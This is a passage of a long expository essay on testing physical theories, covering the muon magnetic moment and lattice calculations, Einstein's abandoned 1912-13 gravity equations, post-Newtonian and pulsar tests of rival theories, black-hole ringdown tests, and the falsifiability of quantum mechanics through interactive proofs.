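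It did so in May 2025. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, gave two reasons. First, a Russian experiment called CMD-3 had measured a higher rate of pion pairs than earlier experiments, and the collision data now disagreed too much to average meaningfully. Second, more than a dozen new lattice papers had appeared. The Initiative therefore took the hadronic term from lattice calculations alone and gave no estimate from collision data. Fermilab announced its final measurement on 3 June, six days after the new prediction went online. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, had reduced the uncertainty to 127 parts per billion. The table's 2025 value is the world average, which is determined mostly by their result.

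The gap closed because the hadronic term rose from 6,931 ± 40 to 7,132 ± 61, the values in *Precision Muon Physics* (2026). That rise of 201 is five times the uncertainty that the theorists had stated in 2020. The new, wider uncertainty with the old central value would still have left a gap of 4.1 standard deviations. If the theorists had kept the old prediction, the final measurement would have been 5.8 standard deviations above it, more than the five that particle physicists usually require before they claim a discovery.

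The prediction is four times less certain than the measurement, so their present agreement is a weaker test of the Standard Model than the measurement's precision alone would allow. Unknown particles could add as much as 160 to a, about what the W, Z and Higgs particles contribute in total, and the prediction and measurement would still be within two standard deviations of each other.

### Judging a calculation nobody can repeat by hand

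Lattice calculations run for months on some of the world's largest computers, so nobody can check one line by line, and physicists have to judge them by other means. Those means still require a supercomputer to finish the calculation, which it cannot do for some predictions in quantum mechanics.

One way to check a calculation is to have other groups repeat it. Hertzog and Hoferichter count 17 papers from 8 independent lattice collaborations behind the 2025 value, although only three of the calculations cover almost the whole hadronic term. The groups put quarks on the grid in different ways. Their methods have different errors on a coarse grid but should converge on the same answer as the spacing shrinks to zero, so their agreement is better evidence than that of Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert. All the groups must still allow for the differences in mass and charge between the two lightest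 quarks, and extract a faint signal from noise at long distances. The Theory Initiative added uncertainty for both problems.

Lattice groups can check their results against each other on parts of the answer that are easier to compute. A lattice calculation adds up contributions from different stretches of time on the grid. The coarseness of the grid causes the most trouble in the shortest stretches, and noise causes the most in the longest. In 2018 a lattice group proposed splitting the total into three *windows*. The middle one, which supplies about a third of the total, largely avoids both problems, so groups can compare precise results for it long before any of them can compute the whole term as precisely. Physicists can also calculate the same partial quantity from collision data by weighting the collision energies to match each window. Comparing only the totals would reveal a disagreement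 between the two methods, but comparing windows can help physicists look for its source.

Such a comparison would have helped Clairaut. The first term of his series depends on the Sun's average effect, and the second on how the Sun distorts the orbit. If he had compared the predicted distortions with the Moon's observed positions, he would have tested the part of the calculation he had neglected.

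The experimenters used blinding, hiding information from the analysts so that they could not steer towards an answer they wanted. The Fermilab measurement depended on timing the turning of the muons' magnetic axes. Two people outside the analysis, Greg Bock and Joe Lykken, set the frequency of the experiment's clock and monitored its stability, according to the acknowledgements of *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024). Without the true frequency, the analysts could not convert their results into a value of a. Several teams, each blinded from the others, also separately worked out the corrections, which together moved the raw result by about four times its final uncertainty.

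Several lattice groups have blinded their calculations too. They had particular reason to, since they knew the measured value and might be tempted to match it. The Theory Initiative settled its 2025 prediction before Fermilab announced its final result, but this gave limited protection against bias because Fermilab had already published results in 2021 and 2023.

Blinding only protects against adjusting a calculation to get the result one hopes for. It would not have helped with the Moon, because none of the three mathematicians was adjusting the calculation to match the observed value, though all of them would have been glad to reach it. Their mistake was in a step that each of them considered harmless.

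### What still disagrees

The newest calculation, by the Budapest group and its partners, uses lattice results for most of the hadronic term and collision data for a small part at long distances, where lattice results are noisiest. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, put the calculation's precision at 0.45%, about twice as good as the 2025 average. According to the German press release *Verhalten im Einklang mit Standardmodell* (2026), the resulting prediction lies within half a standard deviation of the measured value.

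This has left a different conflict, between the lattice calculation and earlier experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) points out that the older predictions came partly from experiments. If the lattice value is right, something must be wrong with those experiments or with how people used them. Cohen's *Decade-long muon calculation shrinks hope for a fifth force of nature* reports that in one window the new lattice result differs from the older collision data by 4.3 standard deviations. For individual experiments, the difference is 6.2 standard deviations for KLOE in Italy and 3.5 for BaBar in California, but only 1.3 for CMD-3.

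Beltran and colleagues found a similar conflict in a smaller correction that also depends on photons turning into quarks. Their lattice value differs by 4.6 standard deviations from the value based on collision data without CMD-3. This is weaker confirmation than an independent test would be, because both comparisons use the same collision rates, weighted differently, and errors in those rates would affect both.

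CMD-3 and KLOE measured the same process, and their results differ by more than five standard deviations. Aliberti and colleagues found no scientific grounds for discarding either result or any of the other data. Anyone who trusts CMD-3 because it agrees with the lattice can no longer use it as an independent check on the lattice.

The BaBar team's results have since changed. In January 2026 it released a preliminary blind analysis with twice as much data as in 2009, which told pions from muons by the angles at which they fly off instead of by identifying each particle. The pion contribution came to about 5,142, close to the 5,133 of 2009, and the team wrote in *New precise measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026) that the agreement "proves the robustness of both analyses". The final value, in *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section* (2026), is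 higher, at 5,258 ± 52.

This is about two standard deviations above the 2009 result, so the two analyses are still compatible. But the increase of 125 is more than half the 201 by which the theorists had raised the whole hadronic term, and in the same direction. The 2020 prediction averaged several experiments, so the increase would not carry over to it in full. Before relying on the new pion result, the team had tested its method on muon pairs, whose rate theorists can calculate accurately. The measured rate was 0.992 of the predicted rate, with an uncertainty of about 0.007. This was a good test on an easier quantity, but it could not reveal errors that affect only pions.

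One possible error of that kind is an approximation that several experiments share. Colliding particles and the pions they produce emit photons, which experimenters correct for with simulations. Many simulations treated the pion as a point, although it has size and internal structure. The CMD-3 team found that such a simulation could not reproduce the difference between the numbers of pions flying forwards and backwards. Theorists removed the mismatch by accounting for the pion's structure.

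For CMD-3, this does not change the total rate, because the effect cancels when summed over all directions. BaBar and KLOE use a different technique, in which one of the colliding particles first emits a photon. Related corrections need not cancel there, and physicists are still working them out. Hertzog and Hoferichter think it quite conceivable that these corrections will bring the experiments closer together.

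If they do, several respected groups will have repeated Clairaut's mistake by leaving out the same small effect. But the explanation cannot be quite so simple, because BaBar and KLOE use the same technique and disagree with each other. Their collision energies and rules for selecting events differ, so the same omission could have affected them by different amounts, but nobody has yet shown that it did.

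*Why Solving the Muon Puzzle Doesn't Solve the Puzzle* (2025), a post by the physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons, argues that the real puzzle is why the confidence physicists had calculated was wrong. This seems right, and it applies to the Moon as well. An uncertainty can only cover the sources of error that somebody has thought of. Clairaut's error was about ten times what he would have expected from the size of m. The 2020 muon value moved by five times its stated uncertainty, although the group had widened that uncertainty to allow for the disagreement between BaBar and KLOE.

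A new method with different sources of error would help more than repeating an existing one. The MUonE experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, aims to obtain the hadronic term by scattering muons off electrons, without counting pions or using a grid. Its 2025 test run aimed only at a precision of about 20%, while the disputed difference is 3%.

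## General relativity: the right equations rejected, and rivals that passed the same tests

Clairaut doubted a correct theory because he had miscalculated what it predicted. Albert Einstein made a different mistake in the winter of 1912–13. He wrote down equations for gravity that agree with Newton's wherever astronomers had found Newton's accurate, then dropped them, partly because he was wrong about the form Newton's theory would take within his own. He published the wrong equations in 1913, which did reduce to Newton's in the way he expected.

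### The assumption that space stays flat

General relativity describes gravity with a *metric*, a set of numbers at each point that converts differences in position and time into lengths and clock readings. Around a body like the Sun, four of these numbers matter. The time component sets how fast clocks run, and the three space components set lengths in the three directions. Far from all matter, all four have fixed values and space is *flat*, meaning it obeys Euclid's geometry. *Field equations* determine how matter changes the metric.

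Earlier in 1912, Einstein had developed a preliminary theory of static (unchanging) gravity in which only the time component varied from place to place. He concluded that any correct theory must leave space flat wherever gravity is weak and static. Weinstein (2019), in *Why did Einstein Reject the November Tensor in 1912-1913*, traces the effects of this assumption through Einstein's Zurich notebook, where he tried out field equations with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

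One candidate used the *Ricci tensor*, a measure of curvature calculated from the metric. For weak fields, Einstein could reduce it to a form very close to Newton's law if he used coordinates that satisfied a certain condition. He seemed to need a second condition to conserve energy and momentum. Together, the two conditions required the metric's time component and three space components to add up to the same total everywhere, which is impossible if only the time component varies.

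Einstein considered several candidate equations for gravity. In the weak field around matter at rest, they change the time component of the metric in proportion to (1 − k) times the density of matter, and each space component in proportion to k times the density, where k differs between candidates. His first version had k = 0, which leaves space flat. A later version had k = ½, which changes each space component as much as the time component. Weinstein points out that this is the weak-field form of the field equations he published on 25 November 1915, which physicists still use. Einstein had abandoned the k = ½ version because it did not leave space flat. Soon after abandoning it, he mistakenly convinced himself that bodies could all fall at the same rate, as Galileo had found, only if space was flat.

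Newton's theory does not in fact need flat space. In general relativity, a freely falling body takes the path along which its own clock advances the most. For each second that passes far from all matter, the clock of a body moving at speed v advances by

1 − (U + ½v²)/c² − γUv²/c⁴ + …

seconds. U is GM/r for a body at distance r from a mass M, G is Newton's gravitational constant, and γ = k/(1 − k) is the change in the space components relative to the change in the time component. The dots stand for other very small terms. The bracket (U + ½v²) alone gives Newton's law of motion, and it does not contain γ. The curvature of space enters only in the next term, which is smaller than U/c² by a factor of about v²/c². For a stone falling at 10 metres per second, that factor is about one in a million billion.

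Measurements on slow bodies therefore reveal almost nothing about γ. Einstein had added to the correspondence check a requirement that no measurement supported. For a falling stone, the equations he abandoned would have matched Newton's answer far more closely than anyone could measure. He saw this by December 1915. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) quotes a postcard in which he explained that Newton's theory is so simple only because the space components drop out of a body's equations of motion in the first approximation.

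### Why he gave the equations up

After abandoning k = ½, Einstein tried one part of the Ricci tensor on its own. Historians call it the November tensor because he used it as the basis for the equations he published on 4 November 1915. In 1912–13, however, he gave it up and built different equations starting from the conservation of energy and momentum. He published these with Grossmann before the end of June 1913, in a paper whose title includes the German word for "outline", and they became known as the *Entwurf* theory. Grossmann wrote in the paper that the Ricci tensor does not reduce to Newton's law for weak static fields. In November 1915 Einstein told the mathematician David Hilbert that finding the right equations had been easy, and the hard part had been recognising them as a natural generalisation of Newton's law.

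Historians disagree about what had stopped him, and Weinstein reviews their accounts. John Stachel blames the assumption of flat space. His best evidence is a postcard of December 1915 in which Einstein predicted that his friend Michele Besso would be surprised to see the space components vary. The assumption explains well why Einstein abandoned k = ½, but it explains less well why he gave up the November tensor. As John Norton has pointed out, the condition Einstein used to extract Newton's law from that tensor allows a static field with flat space.

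The trouble with the November tensor came from rotation. Einstein wanted to count the outward force people feel on a merry-go-round as a kind of gravity, so his equations had to hold in rotating coordinates, but the conditions he had imposed did not. Jürgen Renn and Michel Janssen argue that he misunderstood the purpose of such conditions. A modern physicist chooses convenient coordinates to compare a theory with Newton's, and the choice does not limit the theory itself. Einstein made the condition part of the theory, so he needed the same condition to give Newton's law, conserve energy and allow rotation, and none he tried did all three.

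Norton thinks Einstein understood at first that he could choose coordinates freely. Einstein wrote beside one early equation in the notebook that it was valid for coordinates that satisfy a stated condition. Norton thinks he went wrong later, by treating each coordinate system as physically real. Renn and Tilman Sauer describe a broader conflict between four requirements, of which agreement with Newton carried the most weight. Weinstein considers the question unsettled and combines several of these accounts. She doubts that Einstein had the modern idea in 1912, because even on the early pages he used one condition for two purposes.

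The dates support Renn and Janssen's explanation for the November tensor. When Einstein returned to it on 4 November 1915, he recovered Newton's law from equations of the k = 0 kind, which leave space flat. He learned only later that month, while working on Mercury's orbit, that space need not be flat, so he can't have needed to give up flat space before accepting the November tensor. The two explanations seem to fit different pages of the notebook, and in both cases his equations were better than his method of comparing them with Newton's.

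### Eighteen arcseconds

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers observed 45 more, give or take 5, which Newton's theory could not explain.

In June 1913 Einstein and Besso calculated how much the *Entwurf* theory would add to the advance of Mercury's perihelion. Their first answer was 1,821 arcseconds per century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets together, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. They had used a value for the Earth's volume that was wrong by a factor of ten, which made the Sun's mass ten times too large. Because the formula squares the Sun's mass, their answer was a hundred times too large, and the correct figure was 18 arcseconds.

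Einstein did not publish this result, and he kept working on the theory. He and Besso looked for other effects, such as the Sun's rotation, that might supply the missing 25 or so arcseconds, but the effect of the rotation was far too small and in the wrong direction. In December 1914 the Dutch physicist Johannes Droste published the figure of 18. Janssen and Renn consider Einstein's persistence perfectly rational. They argue that a real prediction of 1,800 would have refuted the theory, whereas explaining less than half of the discrepancy was merely disappointing.

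This is fair, since Newton's theory explained none of it. But the *Entwurf* theory therefore agreed with Newton's where Newton's was accurate, and improved on it at Mercury. An examiner who compared only those two theories would rightly have preferred the *Entwurf* theory, even though it was wrong. The examiner could still have seen that something was missing. Mercury's orbit was outside Newton's tested region, because astronomers had measured it and found his theory inaccurate there. It was therefore a regime-shift test that needed no new instrument, and the *Entwurf* theory had only partly passed it.

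On 18 November 1915 Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new equations added 43 arcseconds to the advance of Mercury's perihelion each century. He later explained to Besso that this was much more than the two of them had found in 1913 because the space components now varied and contributed to the motion. Mercury travels at about 47 kilometres per second, for which v²/c² is only 25 billionths, but the effect builds up over some 415 orbits a century. A week later he published the final equations, with k = ½. Norton notes that Einstein made this change only after the Mercury calculation had shown him that space could curve.

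Einstein published equations based on the November tensor two weeks before he announced the 43 arcseconds, so the measurement of Mercury was not what first led him back to the tensor. He did list the 18 arcseconds predicted by the *Entwurf* theory among his reasons for abandoning it. Another reason was that the theory did not hold in rotating coordinates, the same fault for which he seems to have rejected the November tensor earlier.

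### Two numbers for a whole family of theories

Physicists have since proposed many rivals to general relativity. They can test most of them together with the *parametrized post-Newtonian framework*, which describes the first corrections to Newton's theory by a few numbers. Around a spherical body, apart from fixed factors, the metric is

time component: 1 − 2U/c² + 2βU²/c⁴

space components: 1 + 2γU/c²

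The number γ, defined above, measures how much space curves, and β measures how far the effects of gravity depart from simple addition. Both equal 1 in general relativity. *Parametrizations for tests of gravity* (2019) describes the framework's other parameters, which are zero in general relativity. They allow for theories that single out a place or a state of motion, or that fail to conserve energy or momentum.

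Anyone who knows a theory's γ and β can work out its predictions for the solar system:

light bending at the Sun's edge = 1.75″ × (1 + γ)/2

Mercury's extra advance = 43″ × (2 + 2γ − β)/3

The *Entwurf* theory has γ = 0, and its 18 arcseconds correspond to β = ¾. It also predicts only half the true light bending. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russian authorities interned him. A good measurement would have shown Einstein, more than a year before he worked it out, that space is not flat.

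The best measurement of γ comes from the Cassini spacecraft. In 2002, while Cassini was flying to Saturn, its radio signals passed close to the Sun, whose gravity delayed them by up to about a quarter of a millisecond per round trip. The delay is proportional to 1 + γ. *Post-Newtonian parameters gamma and beta of scalar-tensor gravity with a general potential* (2013) gives the result as γ − 1 = (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵. The flat space of 1913 is more than 40,000 standard deviations from this value. To measure β, astronomers bounce laser light off the Moon to see whether the Earth and the Moon fall towards the Sun at the same rate. According to *Science, Technology and Mission Design for the Laser Astrometric Test Of Relativity*, this gives β − 1 = (0.9 ± 1.1) × 10⁻⁴.

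One measurement of γ can rule out theories that nobody had thought of when Cassini flew. But physicists must first calculate each theory's γ correctly, and in one famous case they used an approximation that fails near the Sun.

### Massive gravity and three quarters of the light bending

Quantum physicists expect a particle, the *graviton*, to carry gravity as the photon carries light. The graviton has no mass in general relativity, but *massive gravity* gives it a small mass, which makes gravity weaken faster beyond some very large distance. Theorists have hoped this could explain why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. A small enough mass ought to make no difference inside the solar system.

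In 1970 Hendrik van Dam and Martinus Veltman, and independently Vladimir Zakharov, found that even a tiny graviton mass seemed to make a large difference. In the weak-field equations, any nonzero mass changes the coefficient k from ½ to ⅓. A massive graviton has extra modes, one of which adds to the pull between ordinary masses but does not act on light. Physicists must set the strength of gravity to match the planets' orbits, and the theory then predicts too little bending of light.

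| | k | γ | Light bending at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's 1913 theory | 0 | 0 | 0.88″ |
| Massive gravity, weak-field approximation | ⅓ | ½ | 1.31″ |
| General relativity | ½ | 1 | 1.75″ |

Even a tiny graviton mass would have reduced the bending of light by a quarter, to 1.31 arcseconds. Astronomers could already measure the bending well enough to rule out that value, so they seemed to have shown that the graviton's mass was exactly zero.

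Arkady Vainshtein replied in 1972 that the weak-field approximation fails near the Sun. The next term in the expansion is larger than the first by a factor of roughly (R/r)⁵, where r is the distance from the Sun and

R = (GMλ⁴/c²)^(1/5)

Here M is the Sun's mass, and λ is the distance beyond which gravity fades. A lighter graviton makes λ larger and the approximation worse. If the graviton has mass, the slower vibrations in a gravitational-wave signal would lag behind the faster ones, so these signals limit how heavy it can be. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (2026), in *GWTC-4.0*, put the limit at 1.92 × 10⁻²³ electronvolts (a unit particle physicists use for mass). At that mass, R is nearly 200 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so all the planets lie well inside it. At the Sun's edge, the second term would be about 10²³ times as large as the first, whereas Clairaut's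 second term was only 70% of his first.

Vainshtein suggested that the full equations would give nearly the same results as general relativity inside this radius. He did not prove it, but numerical solutions from about 2009 onwards support him. Massive gravity also had a second problem. David Boulware and Stanley Deser showed, also in 1972, that its full equations generally allow negative energies, which would make empty space unstable. The original theory therefore deserved to be rejected for this fault, not for its prediction about light bending. Claudia de Rham, Gregory Gabadadze and Andrew Tolley found a version without the fault in 2010.

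Massive gravity has not been confirmed either. To affect the expansion of the universe, the graviton would need a mass of only about 10⁻³³ electronvolts, ten billion times below the upper limit set by gravitational-wave observations. Vainshtein's argument removed an objection to the theory but added no evidence for it. Neither his argument nor Einstein's return to the equations he had rejected needed a new measurement. Both required someone to work out again how the new theory behaves in conditions where the old one is accurate.

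### Dark-energy models and the speed of gravity

Vainshtein's effect also made it easier for wrong theories to pass. Some theorists proposed that *dark energy*, the name for whatever speeds up the expansion of the universe, is a new field that acts across the whole universe. In their equations, the same effect suppresses this field near stars and planets. Such a model can agree with general relativity to within the errors of Cassini and lunar ranging even though it describes the universe quite differently. More precise measurements in the solar system could distinguish the two only if the suppressed field still has an effect large enough to detect.

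In many of these models, the field also changes the speed of gravitational waves. On 17 August 2017 the LIGO and Virgo detectors recorded waves from GW170817, a merger of two neutron stars about 130 million light-years away. Gamma rays from the merger arrived 1.7 seconds later. Over that distance, the delay corresponds to a difference in speed of less than one part in 10¹⁵. Nobody knows exactly when the gamma rays were emitted, but allowing ten seconds for this loosens the limit only to a few parts in 10¹⁵.

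Within months, several groups of theorists pointed out that this excluded a large class of dark-energy models, including the more elaborate Galileon models. Theorists could save the excluded models only by adjusting the equations so that gravitational waves travel at exactly the speed of light. Models in which the field never affected the waves' speed survived. Massive gravity also survived, because its graviton is so light that it travels at almost exactly the speed of light.

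In 2018 de Rham and Scott Melville argued that the test may not apply to many of these models. These are approximations that hold only at low frequencies, and the waves that LIGO detects, at around 100 vibrations a second, may have too high a frequency for them. Lower-frequency waves could still travel at a different speed from light. If de Rham and Melville are right, physicists will need a detector for those waves, such as the planned space mission LISA, to test the models. Their objection does not make the models any more likely to be true.

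### A field that appears only in neutron stars

Thibault Damour and Gilles Esposito-Farèse described another way of passing the solar-system tests in 1993. Their theories add a *scalar field*, a single number at each point of space, to Einstein's metric. Two constants describe how it acts on matter. Call them a, the strength of its coupling to matter far from any star, and b, the rate at which this strength changes as the field grows. *Big bang nucleosynthesis constraints on scalar-tensor theories of gravity* gives the resulting parameters, which in this notation are

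γ − 1 = −2a²/(1 + a²)

β − 1 = ½ba²/(1 + a²)²

Cassini's result requires a² to be below about 10⁻⁵. But if a is zero, both γ and β are exactly 1, whatever the value of b. Every such theory makes the same predictions as general relativity for these solar-system tests, so more precise versions of them would not reveal b.

The theories differ inside very dense stars. If b is negative, dense matter makes a small disturbance of the field grow. In an ordinary star the disturbance spreads out and fades before this matters. In a compact enough star it grows until the star has a strong field of its own, which physicists call *spontaneous scalarization*. A ruler squeezed from both ends behaves similarly, staying straight until the force passes a threshold and then bowing. A rough estimate, which treats the star as a ball of uniform density and ignores its pressure, puts the threshold at

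|b| × GM/(Rc²) = π²/12 ≈ 0.82

where M and R are now the star's mass and radius. For the Sun, GM/(Rc²) is about two millionths, so b would have to be below about −390,000. For a neutron star, the collapsed core of a massive star, it is about 0.2, and b need only be below about −4. Damour and Esposito-Farèse found nearly the same value by a full calculation, which they explain in *Tensor-scalar gravity and binary-pulsar experiments*.

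Astronomers can look for the effect with pulsars, which are neutron stars that emit regular radio pulses as they spin. When a pulsar orbits another star, astronomers can measure its motion very precisely from the arrival times of the pulses. The pair loses energy to gravitational waves, so the orbit shrinks. If the scalar field couples more strongly to one star than to the other, the pair also emits *dipole waves*, which do not exist in general relativity, and the orbit shrinks faster.

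The pulsar J1913+1102 is well suited to this test because it and its companion, another neutron star, have unusually different masses. Miao, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Improved proper motion and gravity tests with PSR J1913+1102*, combined 13 years of observations from the Arecibo and FAST radio telescopes. Assuming general relativity, they found masses of 1.599 and 1.290 times the Sun's. The stars orbit each other every 4.95 hours, and this period shortens by about 15 millionths of a second each year. The measured rate agrees with general relativity and has an uncertainty of about 1.3%, a fifth of the previous uncertainty. As a rough guide, a difference of 0.002 between the two stars' couplings would have increased the rate by about 7%.

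Pulsar astronomers took about three decades to rule out scalarization, an effect that the solar-system measurements could not reveal. Early pulsar results required b to be above about −4.5, which left a narrow range in which the effect was still possible. According to *Testing Gravity with Binary Pulsars in the SKA Era* (2025), seven binary pulsars now limit a neutron star's coupling to about 0.006, which rules out the effect in the original theory.

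Modified versions have survived. *X-ray pulsed light curves of highly compact neutron stars* (2024) notes that some predict scalarization only in the heaviest neutron stars, so limits for stars of 1.4 solar masses need not hold at 2.1. That makes the result from Miao and colleagues at 1.6 solar masses useful. Other versions give the scalar field a mass, which limits its range. *Gravity Tests with Radio Pulsars in Perturbative and Nonperturbative Regimes* (2022) considers ranges of 10 and 20 kilometres, about the size of the star. The two stars of J1913+1102 are about 1.5 million kilometres apart, so a field with that range would have no measurable effect on their orbit. Gravitational waves from neutron stars that are about to collide can test some of these versions, because the stars come much closer to each other.

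Theorists had good physical reasons to study fields with mass. But a learner searching for theories that match the known results could add a mass or a threshold just as easily, and would produce many theories that fit. An examiner should therefore ask whether the learner chose such a constant before or after seeing the data that the theory fits.

### The newest tests with black holes

Merging black holes test gravity where it is strong and changes rapidly. *GWTC-4.0* reports 19 kinds of test on signals from 91 mergers and finds overall agreement with general relativity. There was one partial exception. In one analysis the *ringdown*, the brief vibration of the newly formed black hole, took 16% longer to fade than predicted, with a range of 0 to 34% at 90% confidence. The collaborations think this may be partly due to chance, since the catalogue is limited.

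A much clearer signal supports that view. On 14 January 2025 the two LIGO detectors recorded GW250114, the loudest gravitational-wave signal so far, from two black holes of about 34 and 32 solar masses. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025), by the same collaborations, reports that the fading time was within about 10% of the prediction, with a best estimate 1% away from it.

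The same signal allowed a stricter test. In general relativity, a black hole's mass and spin determine every frequency at which it can vibrate and how fast each vibration fades. Physicists can therefore work out the mass and spin from one vibration and check whether a second one fits. Explaining the data required at least two vibrations. The main vibration's frequency matched the prediction to within a few percent, and the second's to within tens of percent. The team also confirmed, at 4.8 standard deviations, that the final black hole had a larger surface area than the two original ones combined, as Stephen Hawking's area theorem requires.

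These tests cannot detect Damour and Esposito-Farèse's scalar field. *New Perspectives on Spontaneous Scalarization in Black Holes and Neutron Stars* (2022) explains that black holes in their original theory are the same as in general relativity. The field responds only to matter, and a black hole is empty space outside its horizon, so GW250114 would have looked the same if the theory had been true. This holds even though black holes are more compact than neutron stars. The ratio GM/(Rc²), which determines whether a star scalarizes, is about 0.5 for a black hole and about 0.2 for a neutron star.

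The reverse is true of *dynamical Chern–Simons gravity*, a rival theory in which the laws of gravity can differ between a system and its mirror image. Pulsars in wide orbits hardly constrain it, because neutron stars produce too little of its extra field. GW250114 does, because the theory changes how black holes vibrate. The collaborations used the main frequency of the vibration to put an approximate upper limit of 32 to 40 kilometres on the length that sets the strength of the theory's effects.

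A measurement in stronger gravity, or over a longer distance, can rule out a rival to general relativity only if the rival predicts a different result there. Physicists knew to time pulsars to test one rival and measure gravitational waves from black holes to test another because they could read the equations and calculate where each rival departed from general relativity. They could not choose tests this way for a theory they could not read, but if they could run it as a program, they could compare its predictions with the old theory's under many conditions and look for a difference that an instrument could measure.

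## Quantum mechanics where its predictions cannot be computed

Physicists can read the equations of quantum mechanics, and supercomputers can sometimes derive predictions from them, as in lattice calculations. For many large systems, though, nobody can calculate what the theory predicts.

A quantum description can contain too many numbers to compute with. A *qubit*, or quantum bit, is a system with two basic states, 0 and 1, that can also be in a combination of both, called a *superposition*. Describing n qubits takes one number, an *amplitude*, for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n zeros and ones. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability that measuring all the qubits will give that string. Three qubits have 8 amplitudes, 53 have about 9 million billion, which would fill 72 petabytes at eight bytes each, and 500 have more than there are particles in the universe.

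Programmers can avoid storing every amplitude, but every known method that works for all quantum systems takes time that grows exponentially with n on an ordinary, or *classical*, computer. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists, though nobody has proved it.

### When nobody can predict the result

*Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (Aharonov and Vazirani, 2012) argues that the usual method of science, "predict and verify", fails where quantum predictions cannot be computed. Experiments have confirmed some quantum predictions to one part in a trillion, but only for systems that a few amplitudes can describe. Even a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which a great many atoms share one state, behaves in effect like a single two-state system. The theory is therefore untested for large systems with complicated entanglement, and testing it there requires predictions that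 nobody can compute.

A *quantum computer*, which applies a sequence of simple operations (*gates*) to qubits, could compute the predictions quickly. But its answers would be right only if quantum mechanics holds for large systems, which is what the experiment was supposed to test.

Aharonov and Vazirani's solution starts from factoring. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could quickly find the prime factors of very large numbers, which no known classical method can do. Nobody can predict the factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but anyone with an ordinary computer can multiply the quantum computer's answers together and see whether they give the original number. For example, 8,051 is hard to factor in one's head, but it is easy to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A physicist can therefore predict that the output will pass this test without predicting the output itself.

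Nobody can run this experiment at a useful size yet. According to *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026), it would take billions of gates on a few thousand *logical* qubits, each built from many physical qubits to protect it from errors. Factoring is also unusual because its answers are easy to check by multiplying the factors. If a quantum computer reported the average magnetism of a complicated material, there would generally be no such easy check.

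### Theories that no short argument can refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. In *Tractable Falsifiability*, the economists Gradwohl and Shmaya (2013) add that when an observation contradicts the theory, a short proof of the contradiction must exist. They imagine a court in which a plaintiff presents an observation and an argument that the theory rules it out. The court has limited time, so it could not use an argument that would take longer than the age of the universe to check.

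They treat a theory T as the set of observations that it allows. T is *tractably falsifiable* if there is a checking procedure V(x, y), where x is an observation and y is an argument, such that:

- if x contradicts T, some argument y makes V accept the contradiction
- if x is consistent with T, no argument makes V accept

The length of y and the running time of V must grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The argument must exist, but it may be hard to find.

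The main example is about choice. Suppose a theory claims that a person ranks all drinks from best to worst and always takes the best one available. If she takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, her choices form a cycle, which no ranking allows. There are over two billion billion ways to rank 20 drinks, but the critic doesn't need to check them all, because choices that contradict the theory always contain a cycle.

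Now suppose the theory gives her two rankings, and each choice only has to be the best available on one of them. The cycle no longer refutes the theory, because the ranking tea, coffee, juice explains her first two choices and the ranking juice, tea, coffee explains the third. A critic must now show that every way of dividing her choices between two rankings leaves a cycle in at least one group. This is sometimes easy. If she is offered the same three drinks on three days and takes a different one each day, the theory fails, because two rankings have at most two favourites. But 40 choices can be divided in about 550 billion ways, and nobody knows a kind of short argument that can always rule them all out.

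Gradwohl and Shmaya show that no such argument exists in general if NP ≠ coNP, a widely believed but unproved conjecture that for some questions a "yes" always has a short proof while a "no" sometimes has none. The theory's defender has an easier task than the critic, because if two rankings do explain the choices, she can write them down.

They say that their model does not suit physical theories. Choices and prices mean the same thing whichever economic theory is true, but the meanings of weight, time and electric current depend on the physical theory, as the meaning of mass does between Newton and Einstein. Quantum mechanics also fits the model badly because it usually predicts probabilities, so a single output rarely contradicts it outright. The definition is strict too, since a theory fails it if even one contradiction lacks a short proof, however easily people could expose the others.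 Still, the definition shows that a theory can be perfectly clear and wrong without anyone being able to prove the error in a reasonable time.

The two-ranking theory can be refuted again if the court can question the plaintiff. The proof relies on a 1990s result about *interactive proofs*, and it allows the plaintiff unlimited computing power.

### Testing by asking questions

In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted *prover*. Suppose the prover claims that two maps of friendships have different patterns, so that no renaming of the people would turn one into the other. The checker has no time to try every renaming, so she secretly picks one of the maps at random, shuffles the names and asks the prover which map it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the patterns differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right 20 times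 in a row is about one in a million. Proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge draw on the same theory.

Aharonov and Vazirani suggest that an experimenter could question a quantum system in this way, checking whether the results of a sequence of experiments are consistent with each other. They call this an *interactive experiment*. A quantum system must be able to answer the questions, which excludes the unlimited prover in Gradwohl and Shmaya's proof.

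Aharonov had already found such a protocol with Michael Ben-Or and Elad Eban, for a checker who can handle three qubits at a time. The simplest version uses the large device only as a memory. The checker pairs each qubit of her data with a check qubit set to 0, scrambles the pair with a secret random operation and sends it to the device. When she gets the pair back, she undoes the scrambling and measures only the check qubit. If the device has altered the pair, the check qubit comes back as 1 about half the time, because the scrambling was secret. To apply a gate, she recalls the qubits it acts on, applies the gate herself and scrambles the qubits again.

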